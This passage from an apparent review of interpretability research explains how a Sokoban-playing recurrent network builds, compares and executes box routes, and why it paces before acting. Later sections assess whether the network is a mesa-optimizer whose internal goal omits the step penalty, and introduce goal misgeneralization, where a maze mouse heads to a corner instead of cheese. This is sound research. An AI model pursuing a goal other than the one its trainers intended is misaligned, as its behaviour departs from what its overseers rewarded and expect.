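The edit also has a weakness, because it replaces a negative value with a positive one, which the extension kernels would spread as though it were part of a route. Some of the successes may come from this positive value. Setting the neighbour to zero instead would show how much the negative value matters by itself.

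### Why short routes usually win

The agent normally pushes a box along the shortest available route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected a simpler cause than the network comparing route lengths. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects the box to the target first. Its activations then strengthen, suppressing any route that is still incomplete.

The researchers separated the two explanations with a level that offers a route of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 squares on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting hidden state, each with two squares missing before the target, so the network had the same number of squares left to add to each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation through the linear kernels, and the network chose it and deleted the shorter one. When the researchers left three squares missing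 from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the network chose the shorter one.

The outcome depended on how much of each route remained to be built and how strongly it connected. A network that compared total lengths would have chosen the 7-square route both times. Under ordinary conditions, the result is nearly the same as preferring short routes, because both routes start from nothing and the longer one takes more ticks to complete. This preference comes from how fast plans grow, not from a penalty for each square, which the path channels don't contain.

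This test used one level and an artificial starting state, so it doesn't show that the agent often takes long routes in normal play. It does show that the agent could take a long route if that route is already partly marked when a shorter one becomes possible, because the marking could give it an advantage unrelated to its length.

### When the mechanism appears in training

To see when winner-takes-all competition develops, Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of the network from different points in training. In each copy, they measured the average weight with which short-term channels for a direction reinforce themselves ("self") and the average weight between channels for different directions ("cross"), and combined the two as

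$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

The measure is +1 when each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others, and −1 when each inhibits itself and reinforces the others. During the first 10 million training steps, both weights were close to zero and the measure was about −1. It then rose quickly and reached +1 at around 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the two-billion-step training run.

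The measure reaches +1 as soon as both signs are right, however small the weights are. By 19 million steps, then, the weights had the right signs but not their full size. They kept growing for the rest of training, to about 0.5 for self-reinforcement and 0.2 for inhibition.

Behaviour changed over a roughly similar period. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from idle steps before the first move appeared during the first 70 million training steps. Bush and colleagues tested their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also solved more extra levels when given five idle steps. These results fit a planning mechanism that forms early, but they are correlations, and many other things also improve during training.

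Most of the four additional networks also had a clear pattern of self-reinforcement and mutual inhibition, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as resembling parallel bidirectional search. Bidirectional search is an established technique in computer science that can greatly reduce the number of sequences a program has to consider. A program that looks for a ten-move plan with three options at every move may have to consider $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences, whereas searching five moves from each end involves at most $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. Bush and colleagues suggest that this efficiency may explain why the network rivals specialised planning systems that search only forwards. The network updates all squares at once instead of listing sequences one by one, so searching from both ends reduces the number of ticks it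 needs.

The kernels confirm that routes grow from both ends and in parallel. Whether this amounts to search depends on how the network evaluates its options. Bush and colleagues took the fact that the network replaces bad routes as evidence that it evaluates them. They also saw it adapt its plans in levels where walls appeared and disappeared.

Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They thought the network's behaviour strongly suggested search, but they couldn't rule out rules of thumb that span several steps. Inside the network, they found no sign that it represented two plans at the same time or compared the value of different plans. They judged that their probes gave conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of search. They also found no correlation between the idle time a level required and the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm.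 This lack of correlation is weak evidence against search, because the levels that are hard for a program that examines positions one at a time may not be the ones that are hard for a network that extends many routes at once.

The two-route level resolves part of this doubt. For a step or two, the network does represent competing plans at the same time, and the inhibitory kernels determine which one prevails. The 2024 probes could easily have missed this, since they output only one prediction per square and their training data left out the first five steps of each episode, whereas the competition on the two-route level was over by step 2.

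It is harder to establish what the network compares. The 2025 paper argues that path activations are analogous to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state. A connection to a target strengthens a route, an obstacle weakens it, and the extension kernels spread both effects along it. The network then selects the strongest route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk, describe this more cautiously as "sort of a value function".

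The cautious wording is closer to the evidence. The activations do reflect whether a plan will get the box to a target without meeting a wall. But the agent loses 0.1 points per step in training, so a 13-square route should be worth less than a 7-square one, and the longer-path test shows that the activations don't reflect this difference. The activations also determine which route wins, but that isn't enough to make them estimates of future reward. Any winner-takes-all circuit has some quantity that determines the winner, and we wouldn't say that all such circuits estimate future reward.

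The network does estimate value in a separate output, which predicts future reward for use in training. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict this estimate. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variance, depending on the layer, and nearly as much when they received only each channel's average over the board. Probes that read single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes detected the values of different plans.

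The 2025 paper suggests that the network probably makes its estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. The board averages work well, which fits this guess because they reflect how many squares are active. If the guess is right, the network has information about how much pushing remains but doesn't use it to choose between routes.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to impose one of two equally good plans, and found they could make the network stick to it. When they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually found a better one and followed it. The network therefore seems to evaluate plans, yet in the longer-path test it kept the worse route and deleted the better one. The two experiments imposed their plans in different ways. In the longer-path test, both routes were almost complete from the start, so the shorter one may have had no chance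 to connect first.

The network plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, because it forms routes, drops those that fail and acts on what remains. A stricter definition of search from 2024 requires choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome, and the evidence shows the network doing this only in a limited way. It compares routes for a box by whether and how strongly they connect, but the hardest decisions in Sokoban are often about the order in which to push the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain how the network switches between boxes, as when the agent pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first to save steps. Nobody has yet shown how the network searches over orders, if it does.

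### The mesa-optimizer claim

The 2025 paper also presents the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Training optimizes the network's weights to increase reward, and a mesa-optimizer is a second optimizer that emerges inside the trained network. The concern is that its goal might differ from the reward used in training. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, so the evidence that the network is a mesa-optimizer can be no stronger than the evidence that it searches.

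Taufeeque and colleagues identify a difference between the two goals. Training penalises every step, but the activations that select a route do not include this penalty. They call the difference benign, and it is hard to see in ordinary play because the speed at which routes grow already favours short ones. They saw it only when they wrote nearly finished routes into the hidden state. It is therefore a poor example of the danger that mesa-optimizer researchers study, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal.

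*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier experiment at FAR AI, part of the same research programme, in which a network solves mazes by spreading positive values from the start and the goal and negative values from dead ends. A junction gets no value until all but one of its branches have one. It then becomes positive if any of those values is positive, and negative otherwise. The paper calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of possible goals is too limited for it to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

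The Sokoban network uses the same basic method of spreading positive and negative values from square to square. It does considerably more with this method, because it has to choose between routes, handle several boxes and change plans as the board changes. Still, the known part of its algorithm only connects boxes to targets, and the board shows where both are. Calling this algorithm a mesa-optimizer is defensible if the term covers any learned procedure that generates candidate plans and selects among them, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the network has a general ability to pursue goals.

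A more direct test would change the goal without changing the planning mechanism. Researchers could, for instance, edit the channels that mark targets to mark an empty square instead, then check whether the network builds a complete route to that square, abandons it when a wall blocks the way, and pushes a box there. Success would show that the network's goal is a separate component that directs the rest of the algorithm. If the network failed to form a coherent plan, the goal would be harder to separate from the kernels that extend the routes.

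## How the plan turns into moves over a whole Sokoban episode

A finished plan may contain dozens of pushes, but the network outputs only one move at each step. That move changes the board and makes part of the plan out of date. To explain an episode, we need to know how the network picks the next move from its plan and how it updates the plan afterwards. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced both processes through the network's channels.

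### Picking out the next move

The box-movement channels mark where boxes will go, but the network has to output a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it and move down, so one agent-movement channel copies a box-movement channel for downward pushes, shifted up one square. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent's current position to the squares where it has to start pushing. Together, these channels hold the agent's whole route, including the walks between pushes.

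The next move is the part of this route that begins at the agent's square. Four *grid next-action channels*, one for each direction, isolate it. All four receive positive input on the agent's square, partly from a channel that detects the agent at the first tick of each step. The agent-movement channels for each direction then inhibit the next-action channels for the other directions. For example, if the route leaves the agent's square downwards, only "down" keeps its activation there. Some gates also subtract the box-movement channels from the agent-movement channels, which helps remove later moves from the map. By the second tick, the channel for the next move is strongly active on the agent's square. The gate $f$, which the network hardly needs elsewhere, helps accumulate this signal.

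The agent could be anywhere on the board, so the network next discards the location. It takes the highest value of each next-action channel and spreads it to every square of a matching *pooled next-action channel*. If $G_d(x)$ is the activation for direction $d$ at square $x$, an idealised version of the rule is

$$P_d = \max_x G_d(x), \qquad a = \arg\max_d P_d$$

After the third tick, the fully connected layers convert the pooled channels into probabilities for the four moves. The near-perfect intervention scores for both sets of next-action channels support this part of the account.

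### Clearing the executed move

Suppose the agent has just pushed a box right from square $x$ to square $x+1$. The agent now stands on $x$, where the rightward channel still marks the completed push. The kernels that feed each new observation into the path channels detect the agent and the boxes, often with the opposite sign to the plan. The agent's arrival on $x$ therefore adds a negative input to the rightward channel there, which cancels the old activation.

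The mark could come back when the box has further to go, because $x+1$ is also marked and the backward extension kernels would reactivate the square behind it. The signals that stop a route from growing past a box prevent this by adding negative input to the square next to the box's new position. As the agent and the box advance, the route behind them disappears square by square and the route ahead remains.

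After each move, the channels represent the remaining moves in the same format as before, so the explanation of one step can also be applied to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues base this part of their account on the kernels and on the inputs they measured in an example. They don't report blocking the deletion to see whether the agent then tries to repeat old moves.

### A square that two boxes cross

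Deletion alone isn't enough when the plan contains two pushes from the same square and the later one is stored in a long-term channel. Suppose box A must go right from square $S$, and box B will later arrive at $S$ from above and continue down.

Before box A moves, the long-term downward channel already sends input to the short-term downward channel, but the short-term rightward channel keeps the short-term downward channel inactive through the gate $j$.

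Some made-up numbers show how effective this is. The gate $j$ passes its total input through a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let the long-term "down" mark contribute +2 to that input and the short-term "right" mark −6. Let $i$ and $o$ both equal 0.9, and ignore the constant $\mu$ from the simplified update rule. Before the push,

$$j = \sigma(2 - 6) \approx 0.02, \qquad h = 0.9\,\tanh(0.9 \times 0.02) \approx 0.02$$

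Once the agent has pushed box A, the new observation deletes "right" at $S$ and the −6 disappears:

$$j = \sigma(2) \approx 0.88, \qquad h = 0.9\,\tanh(0.9 \times 0.88) \approx 0.59$$

The short-term "down" mark appears without any new decision, because the signal for it was already there. The full sequence at $S$ is as follows.

| Moment | Short-term "right" | Long-term "down" | Short-term "down" |
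|---|---|---|---|
| Before box A moves | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Just after box A moves right | Deleted | Starting to fade | Becoming active |
| When box B reaches $S$ | Inactive | Weaker | Active |
| After box B moves down | Inactive | Inactive | Deleted |

To establish this mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the inputs to one short-term downward channel and averaged them over squares where a push to the right came first and a push down later. The other directions behave similarly, except that the long-term channel for upward pushes doesn't fade when the short-term one takes over. The two-route experiment in the previous section supports the inhibitory part, because both directions stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels connecting them. A more direct test would be to remove the same kernels on a square like $S$ and check whether the agent pushes box A in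 the wrong direction.

### Steering a whole episode

If the marks on the board guide every later step, changing them should change the rest of the episode. Bush and colleagues tested this on two kinds of hand-designed level. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. They made 25 levels of each kind and reflected and rotated them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

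They made two edits to the cell state. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads onto it, repeating this only until the agent or box had made that move. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five probes or five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations.

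| Layer edited | Agent routes, trained probes | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes, trained probes | Box routes, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors did better everywhere, but random vectors also succeeded surprisingly often. The random vectors' success rates had large standard deviations because some sets worked on many levels and others on few. The researchers applied both kinds of vector to the same squares, so almost any disturbance of the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The most convincing evidence that the content of the edit matters comes from the box edits in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked, and the least convincing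 from those in the first layer.

### Why agent edits worked here and failed elsewhere

Edits to the agent's planned route succeeded in over 90% of these levels, but similar edits by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 changed the agent's move in only 7.1% of cases. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

The 2024 experiment used hard Boxoban levels and involved trying to steer the agent in a different direction at an arbitrary point in the episode, whether or not that direction was useful. Bush and colleagues' levels always contain a second route that works. Having that route seems to matter, because the same agent probe worked when Taufeeque and colleagues used it to impose one of two equally good paths on a simple level. Agent-Shortcut levels also test the agent as it walks towards the boxes, which is when the agent-movement channels matter, whereas many steps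 in an ordinary level are pushes.

The 2024 edits changed a single square, while Bush and colleagues suppressed the short route on several squares at every step, so the network had little chance to rebuild it.

The measures of success are harder to compare. In a level with two routes, getting the agent to solve the whole level by the long route may be little harder than changing one move, because most of the difficulty lies at the fork. Once the agent has entered the long path, continuing is a sensible way to finish the level, and the network's ordinary planning will favour it. One successful diversion can therefore count as a successful episode, whereas the 2024 experiment scored every edit separately.

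Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Box edits worked far better than agent edits in 2024, but worse than them in the handmade levels. One possible reason is that changing a box's route often requires the agent to walk round to a different side of the box, and mistaken pushes are harder to undo than mistaken steps.

Repeating the edit probably matters for any route the network would not choose on its own, because the network usually abandons a worse plan once the editing stops. On a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a roundabout box route for four steps, and the network replaced it on the fifth.

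### An approximate readout over many moves

The original network works only on 10 × 10 boards because its fully connected layers expect a fixed number of inputs, but its convolutional layers have no such limit. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the fully connected part, which has about 0.8 million parameters, with a 135-parameter readout. Simple probes on the third layer score each of the four moves at every square. The readout chooses a move by combining the average score, the highest score and the share of squares with a positive score.

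The researchers fitted it to the original network's choices on 3,000 levels. On medium levels outside that set, it agreed with the original on 77.9% of moves. If every disagreement ruined the episode and the disagreements were independent, the chance of getting through 30 moves, the median solution length of the unfiltered training levels, would be

$$0.779^{30} \approx 0.0006$$

or about 1 in 1,800. Yet the network with the small readout solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) that fitted within the trained size. Under the same assumptions, a 45% success rate over 30 moves would require agreement on about 97.4% of moves. The levels came from a different source, a collection that Borgar Þorsteinsson assembled in 2009, and their solutions vary in length, so this comparison is only rough. But the gap is far too large for such differences to explain, so the assumptions must be wrong.

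One reason is that a disagreement isn't always a mistake. If the agent has to walk three squares up and three squares right across open floor, it can do so in 20 different orders, all equally long. The readout may choose "up" where the original network would have chosen "right", and the agent still arrives after six moves.

Real mistakes can also be harmless, because the network receives the actual board after each move and updates its plan from there. A wrong step during a walk changes where the agent stands, but the box routes remain in the hidden state, and the agent-movement channels can connect the new position to them. Bush and colleagues noticed that most mistakes in the plans they decoded were in how the agent would walk when it wasn't pushing a box, and that later steps almost always corrected the mistakes.

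A second calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose only one disagreement in ten is fatal. The chance of a fatal error at each move is then 2.21%, and

$$0.9779^{30} \approx 0.51$$

The figure of one in ten is made up, and the 2024 paper doesn't separate disagreements about pushes from those about walking. Separating them would show whether the readout is most reliable where errors are irreversible.

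The network can also replan when the board changes unexpectedly, though it does so more reliably when its current route is blocked than when a better one opens. Bush and colleagues give five examples in which they added a wall across a planned box route after the first step. In each, the network formed another route over the next few steps. In five other examples they removed a wall to open a better route, and the network switched to it in only three. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives. The winner-takes-all competition could have the same effect, since a finished route suppresses rivals that have only begun to grow.

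The small readout can solve many levels, but it would be a poor tool for predicting exactly where the original network's agent will be at step 30. With 77.9% agreement, the two will usually make different moves somewhere within 30 steps, and from then on they are choosing moves from different positions.

### Larger boards

The small readout also let the researchers test the planning mechanism on boards of other sizes. The network solved 38 of 203 levels (19%) with one side longer than 10 squares, and 64 of 484 (13%) with both sides longer than 10. Its training had included no such boards. In most of the level sets where it solved any levels, the largest one it solved had at most four times the area of the training boards.

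The success rate falls partly because the larger levels in the collection are often harder in ways other than size. The network solved 14 of the 19 larger levels in a beginners' set called "Sokoban Jr. 1". In "Microcosmos", which has no larger levels, it solved only 2 of 40.

To isolate the effect of route length, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels, where the agent has to take boxes from left to right through a series of vertical lanes. The routes are long but involve few real choices. The network solved these levels up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however many idle steps it had for extra computation. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the route.

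The 2025 paper attributes this to activations weakening along a long route. On a 40 × 40 board, the original network couldn't extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a simplified example, if each extension keeps 90% of the activation, about 21% is left after 15 squares ($0.9^{15}$) and 1.5% after 40.

To counter this fading, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels by a constant factor. These kernels update the hidden state from the layer below and from the layer's own previous output. In the simplified illustration, a factor of 1.2 raises 0.9 to 1.08, so the activation no longer fades with distance. In the real network, the gates keep it from growing without limit.

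Taufeeque and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the factor. They attribute success on a 40 × 40 level to a factor of 1.4 in their main text but to 1.2 in their detailed account. They report that with 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and versions of the backtracking level from the previous section up to 40 × 40. Without the change, it could solve the backtracking level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. They also show that with 1.4 on the 40 × 40 backtracking level, the plan gets stuck in a loop, the network can't back out of it, and activations elsewhere change chaotically from step to step. The evidence therefore supports 1.2 for both kinds of level.

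The failure at 1.4 makes sense if the network needs a balance between positive activity, which extends routes, and negative activity, which removes them. Kernels strong enough to preserve any route may also preserve bad ones. With a factor of 1.2, plans still fade on even larger boards.

Changing the weights has an advantage over editing activations because one change affects the entire episode. The successful repair is good evidence that fading plans caused the failures. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the recurrent kernels, which suggests that other channels also help sustain long routes. The demonstrations use two families of handmade levels, so they don't show how many ordinary large levels the repair would solve.

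### What the account leaves unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain how the network switches between boxes, and the path channels indicate the order of pushes only roughly. In 2024, they also trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. It was less accurate than their probe for the next box, and edits based on either probe rarely changed the agent's action. These probes did not find a component that sets the order, if the network has one.

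This gap can decide whether an episode succeeds. In one medium training level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, pushes another box onto the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, which the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in 1973. In that problem, a planner that handles its goals separately undoes one while achieving another. Each push in the loop fits the account of a single step, since it follows a route that connects a box to a target. But the account doesn't explain why the network keeps assigning both boxes to one target. Such loops are rare, and the network usually handles dependencies between boxes correctly, but nobody has identified how.

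The other unexplained behaviour is that irrelevant details affect which plan the network chooses. The choice can also change partway through an episode. On the simple level with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left, without any intervention. Competition between routes can amplify a small difference between them, but that doesn't explain why the agent gave up a good path after three steps.

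## Why the Sokoban agent walks in circles before it acts

At the start of some levels, the Sokoban agent takes a few steps, returns to where it began and only then goes to push a box. The walk moves no boxes, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues described this behaviour in their 2024 paper and called it *pacing*. They argue that training, which lasted two billion steps, encourages pacing despite the lost reward, because the network runs three more ticks at every step and its plan improves in the meantime.

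### What extra computation does to the plan

Researchers can give the network more computation without moving the agent. At a *thinking step*, they show it the same board again and ignore the move it outputs, while its hidden state updates as usual. When Guez and colleagues added up to ten of these idle steps at the start of each level, their DRC networks solved about 5% more of 5,000 medium levels. A simpler LSTM without a grid-shaped memory didn't improve.

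In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and used probes to read its plan after each tick. In all three layers, the plan matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely over the 15 ticks.

They also built levels where an obvious first push is a mistake, 80 for each of four corridor lengths. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but seals the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the shortest length, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. Four more squares required about one more step, as one would expect if the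 plan spreads from square to square. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the planned route grew back from the far end, and the first push changed once the route reached the entrance.

On a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Bush and colleagues also tried replacing the extra time with an edit. At the corridor entrance, they added the probe's vector for stepping into the corridor, which the planned route would have produced there if it had had time to extend that far. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent often solved the level without any thinking steps. This is strong evidence that the extra time helps by letting the agent complete its plan, because supplying one missing piece of the plan had a similar effect.

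### Which levels it saves

With six thinking steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 4.7 percentage points more levels. Their 2025 paper attributes the same gain to showing the first observation ten times, but the detailed results from 2024 fit six. At six steps, 6.87% of all levels went from failed to solved and 2.23% went from solved to failed, a net gain of about 4.6 points. The same breakdown implies that the network solved 76.6% of levels without thinking steps, which matches the rate they report for the medium validation levels.

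The researchers are "moderately confident" that the extra steps help by preventing greedy early moves that make the level unsolvable. In the levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, the agent without them pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it pushed a box to its target by a route that blocked another box from reaching its own. With thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in a workable order. Levels that required more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions.

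More computation doesn't always help. The solve rate dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the agent took longer on some levels it could already solve. After about 200 million training steps, the benefit of thinking steps plateaued on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was getting better at taking extra time when a medium level required it, which would mean that pacing had begun to replace the thinking steps.

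### Evidence from the cycles

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete.

They then compared the plan during cycles with the plan at other times. Because plans generally improve as an episode goes on, they matched each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent wasn't in a cycle.

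| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the box plan at the start of the cycle or at the matching step, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Gain in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

The first row is good evidence that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is harder to interpret, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one at 68%. The plan might have improved just as quickly if the agent had walked straight to a box. The gains are also small, since at 0.96 points per step, six steps of pacing would add less than 6 points and leave the plan well below 68%. But a small gain could still matter, because F1 averages over the whole board, and in the corridor levels a single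 mark at the entrance could decide the outcome.

Experiments that change the amount of computation are more informative. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. With the extra computation already done, the agent evidently had less need to walk in circles.

Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced individual cycles by holding the agent still for $N$ thinking steps when it was about to start a cycle of $N$ steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution to an unfiltered level. In those levels, walking the cycle made no difference to the path that followed. Some of the mismatches in the other levels may be trivial, since two equally long walks across open floor count as different paths.

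This experiment doesn't show that the extra computation was necessary in each case. One could test that by skipping the cycle and making the move that originally followed it, without any extra ticks. If the agent still solved as many levels, the extra computation was unnecessary. The 2024 paper doesn't report such a control.

The original agent has no action for standing still, so it can only delay by moving. In the last experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks for 800 million steps with a do-nothing action that carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. They trained three networks for each do-nothing penalty. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents did nothing. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including idle steps, stayed roughly constant, so the agents were replacing pacing with standing still.

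This is the best evidence that the agent's rewards shape its delays. If the cycles were only navigation errors, the agent would have no obvious reason to replace them with a less penalized way to wait. It is a little surprising that the total didn't rise when the penalty for waiting fell. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that every step still carries a penalty, so finishing quickly remains best. They describe the new networks, which solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, as performing similarly, but that range is about twice the gain from six thinking steps.

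### When a pause is worth its cost

None of these papers calculates whether pacing pays for itself, but the published rewards allow a rough estimate. Suppose the only benefit of a pause is a better chance of earning the 10 points for finishing the level. If $k$ extra steps raise that chance by $\Delta p$, they are worth taking when

$$10\,\Delta p > 0.1\,k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta p > \frac{k}{100}$$

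Each step must therefore raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point. Six steps would have to add more than 6 points, but on medium levels they add 4.7 on average. By this estimate, an agent that paused for six steps in every level would lose reward, while one that paused only when its plan was poor could gain. (With Guez and colleagues' penalty of 0.01, six steps would have to add just 0.6 points.)

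The estimate leaves out two large effects. First, an agent that fails keeps losing 0.1 points per step until time runs out. With a limit of 120 steps, solving a level in 30 moves avoids 9 points in penalties and earns 10 for finishing. At 19 points per solved level, raising the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points is worth about 0.9 points, more than the 0.6 lost to the pause.

Discounting has the opposite effect. In training, each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 3%. Ten points due in 30 steps count as 4.0 points now, but only 3.3 if the agent pauses for six steps first. Counting both effects but still ignoring the rewards for individual boxes, the advantage of solving a level at step $T$ over failing it is

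$$V(T) = 10 \times 0.97^T + 0.1\sum_{t=T}^{119} 0.97^t$$

This gives about 5.3 points for $T = 30$ and 4.4 for $T = 36$. To offset this drop, a six-step pause must raise the chance of success by about a fifth of its current value, for example from 20% to 24% or from 75% to 90%. Pausing is therefore most worthwhile in levels that the agent would probably fail otherwise. The network also trains on unfiltered levels, and by the end of training it solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, so in most levels there is little chance of failure for a pause to reduce. This supports the simpler estimate's conclusion that pacing is worthwhile only when it is selective. The poor plans at the start of cycles suggest that the agent does pace selectively.

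### Could some cycles be accidents?

Taufeeque and colleagues think that a small fraction of cycles may be accidental. They note that the gains in the table overlap, meaning that in some cycles the plan improved no faster than at ordinary steps. This is weak evidence for accidents, because gains at individual steps would vary even if every cycle were useful.

The quarter of early cycles that remained after six thinking steps also can't be taken as a count of accidents, because some levels may require more than six steps. In DRC(1,1), a smaller network that also paces, extra thinking steps removed about 60% of early cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues take this to mean that a larger share of the smaller network's cycles are accidental. But DRC(1,1) runs only one tick per step, so the same number of thinking steps gives it a third as many ticks as DRC(3,3), and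 it may have needed more.

Some cycles clearly have nothing to do with improving the plan. When a level has become unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until the time limit. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded these cycles from the experiment with the do-nothing action.

A cycle could also start by accident and still be useful. While routes are competing, the strongest one may change from step to step, sending the agent one way and then back. Training could have preserved this back-and-forth movement because it delays the first push. Neither of Taufeeque and colleagues' papers tests this by following a cycle through the path channels.

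A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". The researchers concluded that the network probably doesn't represent that it is in a cycle, which would fit the idea that cycles result from an unfinished plan. But the probe's data left out the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles begin, so the result is weak evidence about early cycles.

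### Why a single step doesn't reveal it

Suppose the agent steps left at the start of a cycle because the next-action channel for "left" is the most active. That explanation of the step is correct, but it doesn't show that the agent is about to come back. The step might look like the beginning of a route or like a mistake.

The purpose becomes visible only when we compare the start and end of the cycle. If it lasts $k$ steps, then

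$$o_{t+k} = o_t \qquad \text{but} \qquad h_{t+k} \neq h_t$$

After walking in a circle, the agent sees the same board as before, but its hidden state contains a more developed plan. The ResNet has no hidden state, so it would gain nothing from returning to the same position and repeating the same computation.

Combining single-step explanations can explain what a cycle achieves. The extension kernels lengthen routes at every tick, whether or not the board changes, so applying the same update rule over several steps predicts that the plan will grow while the agent walks. Explaining why the agent circles at all also requires looking at rewards over many training episodes, since the benefit of a cycle may appear only dozens of moves later.

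A researcher correcting an agent's behaviour one step at a time might mistake the step to the left for an error and edit the activations to send the agent straight to a box. That edit could cause the premature push that the pause would have prevented.

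## Goal locations in maze-solving networks

Walking in a circle can help the Sokoban agent because its hidden state changes along the way. Another well-studied group of networks, which steer a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese, has no hidden state. These networks work out where to go afresh at each step from a picture of the maze, so there is no stored plan to track. This raises the question of whether the mouse heads for the same place throughout an episode.

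### A mouse trained with the cheese in one corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the task from Procgen, a set of computer-generated video games. In the original game, a mouse looks for cheese placed at a random spot in each new maze. They changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, then tested the mouse in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse ignored the cheese and walked to the corner.

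They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what training rewarded. In the training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" earned the same reward, so the reward favoured neither goal.

To separate this failure from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$. One is an agent pursuing some reward, and the other is a "device" that follows a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

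$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a probability of about $e^{-14}$ under the first explanation and $e^{-30}$ under the second. A policy that had memorised a single route and failed elsewhere scored as slightly closer to a device. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible as environments grow, so in the mazes the researchers instead watched where the mouse went.

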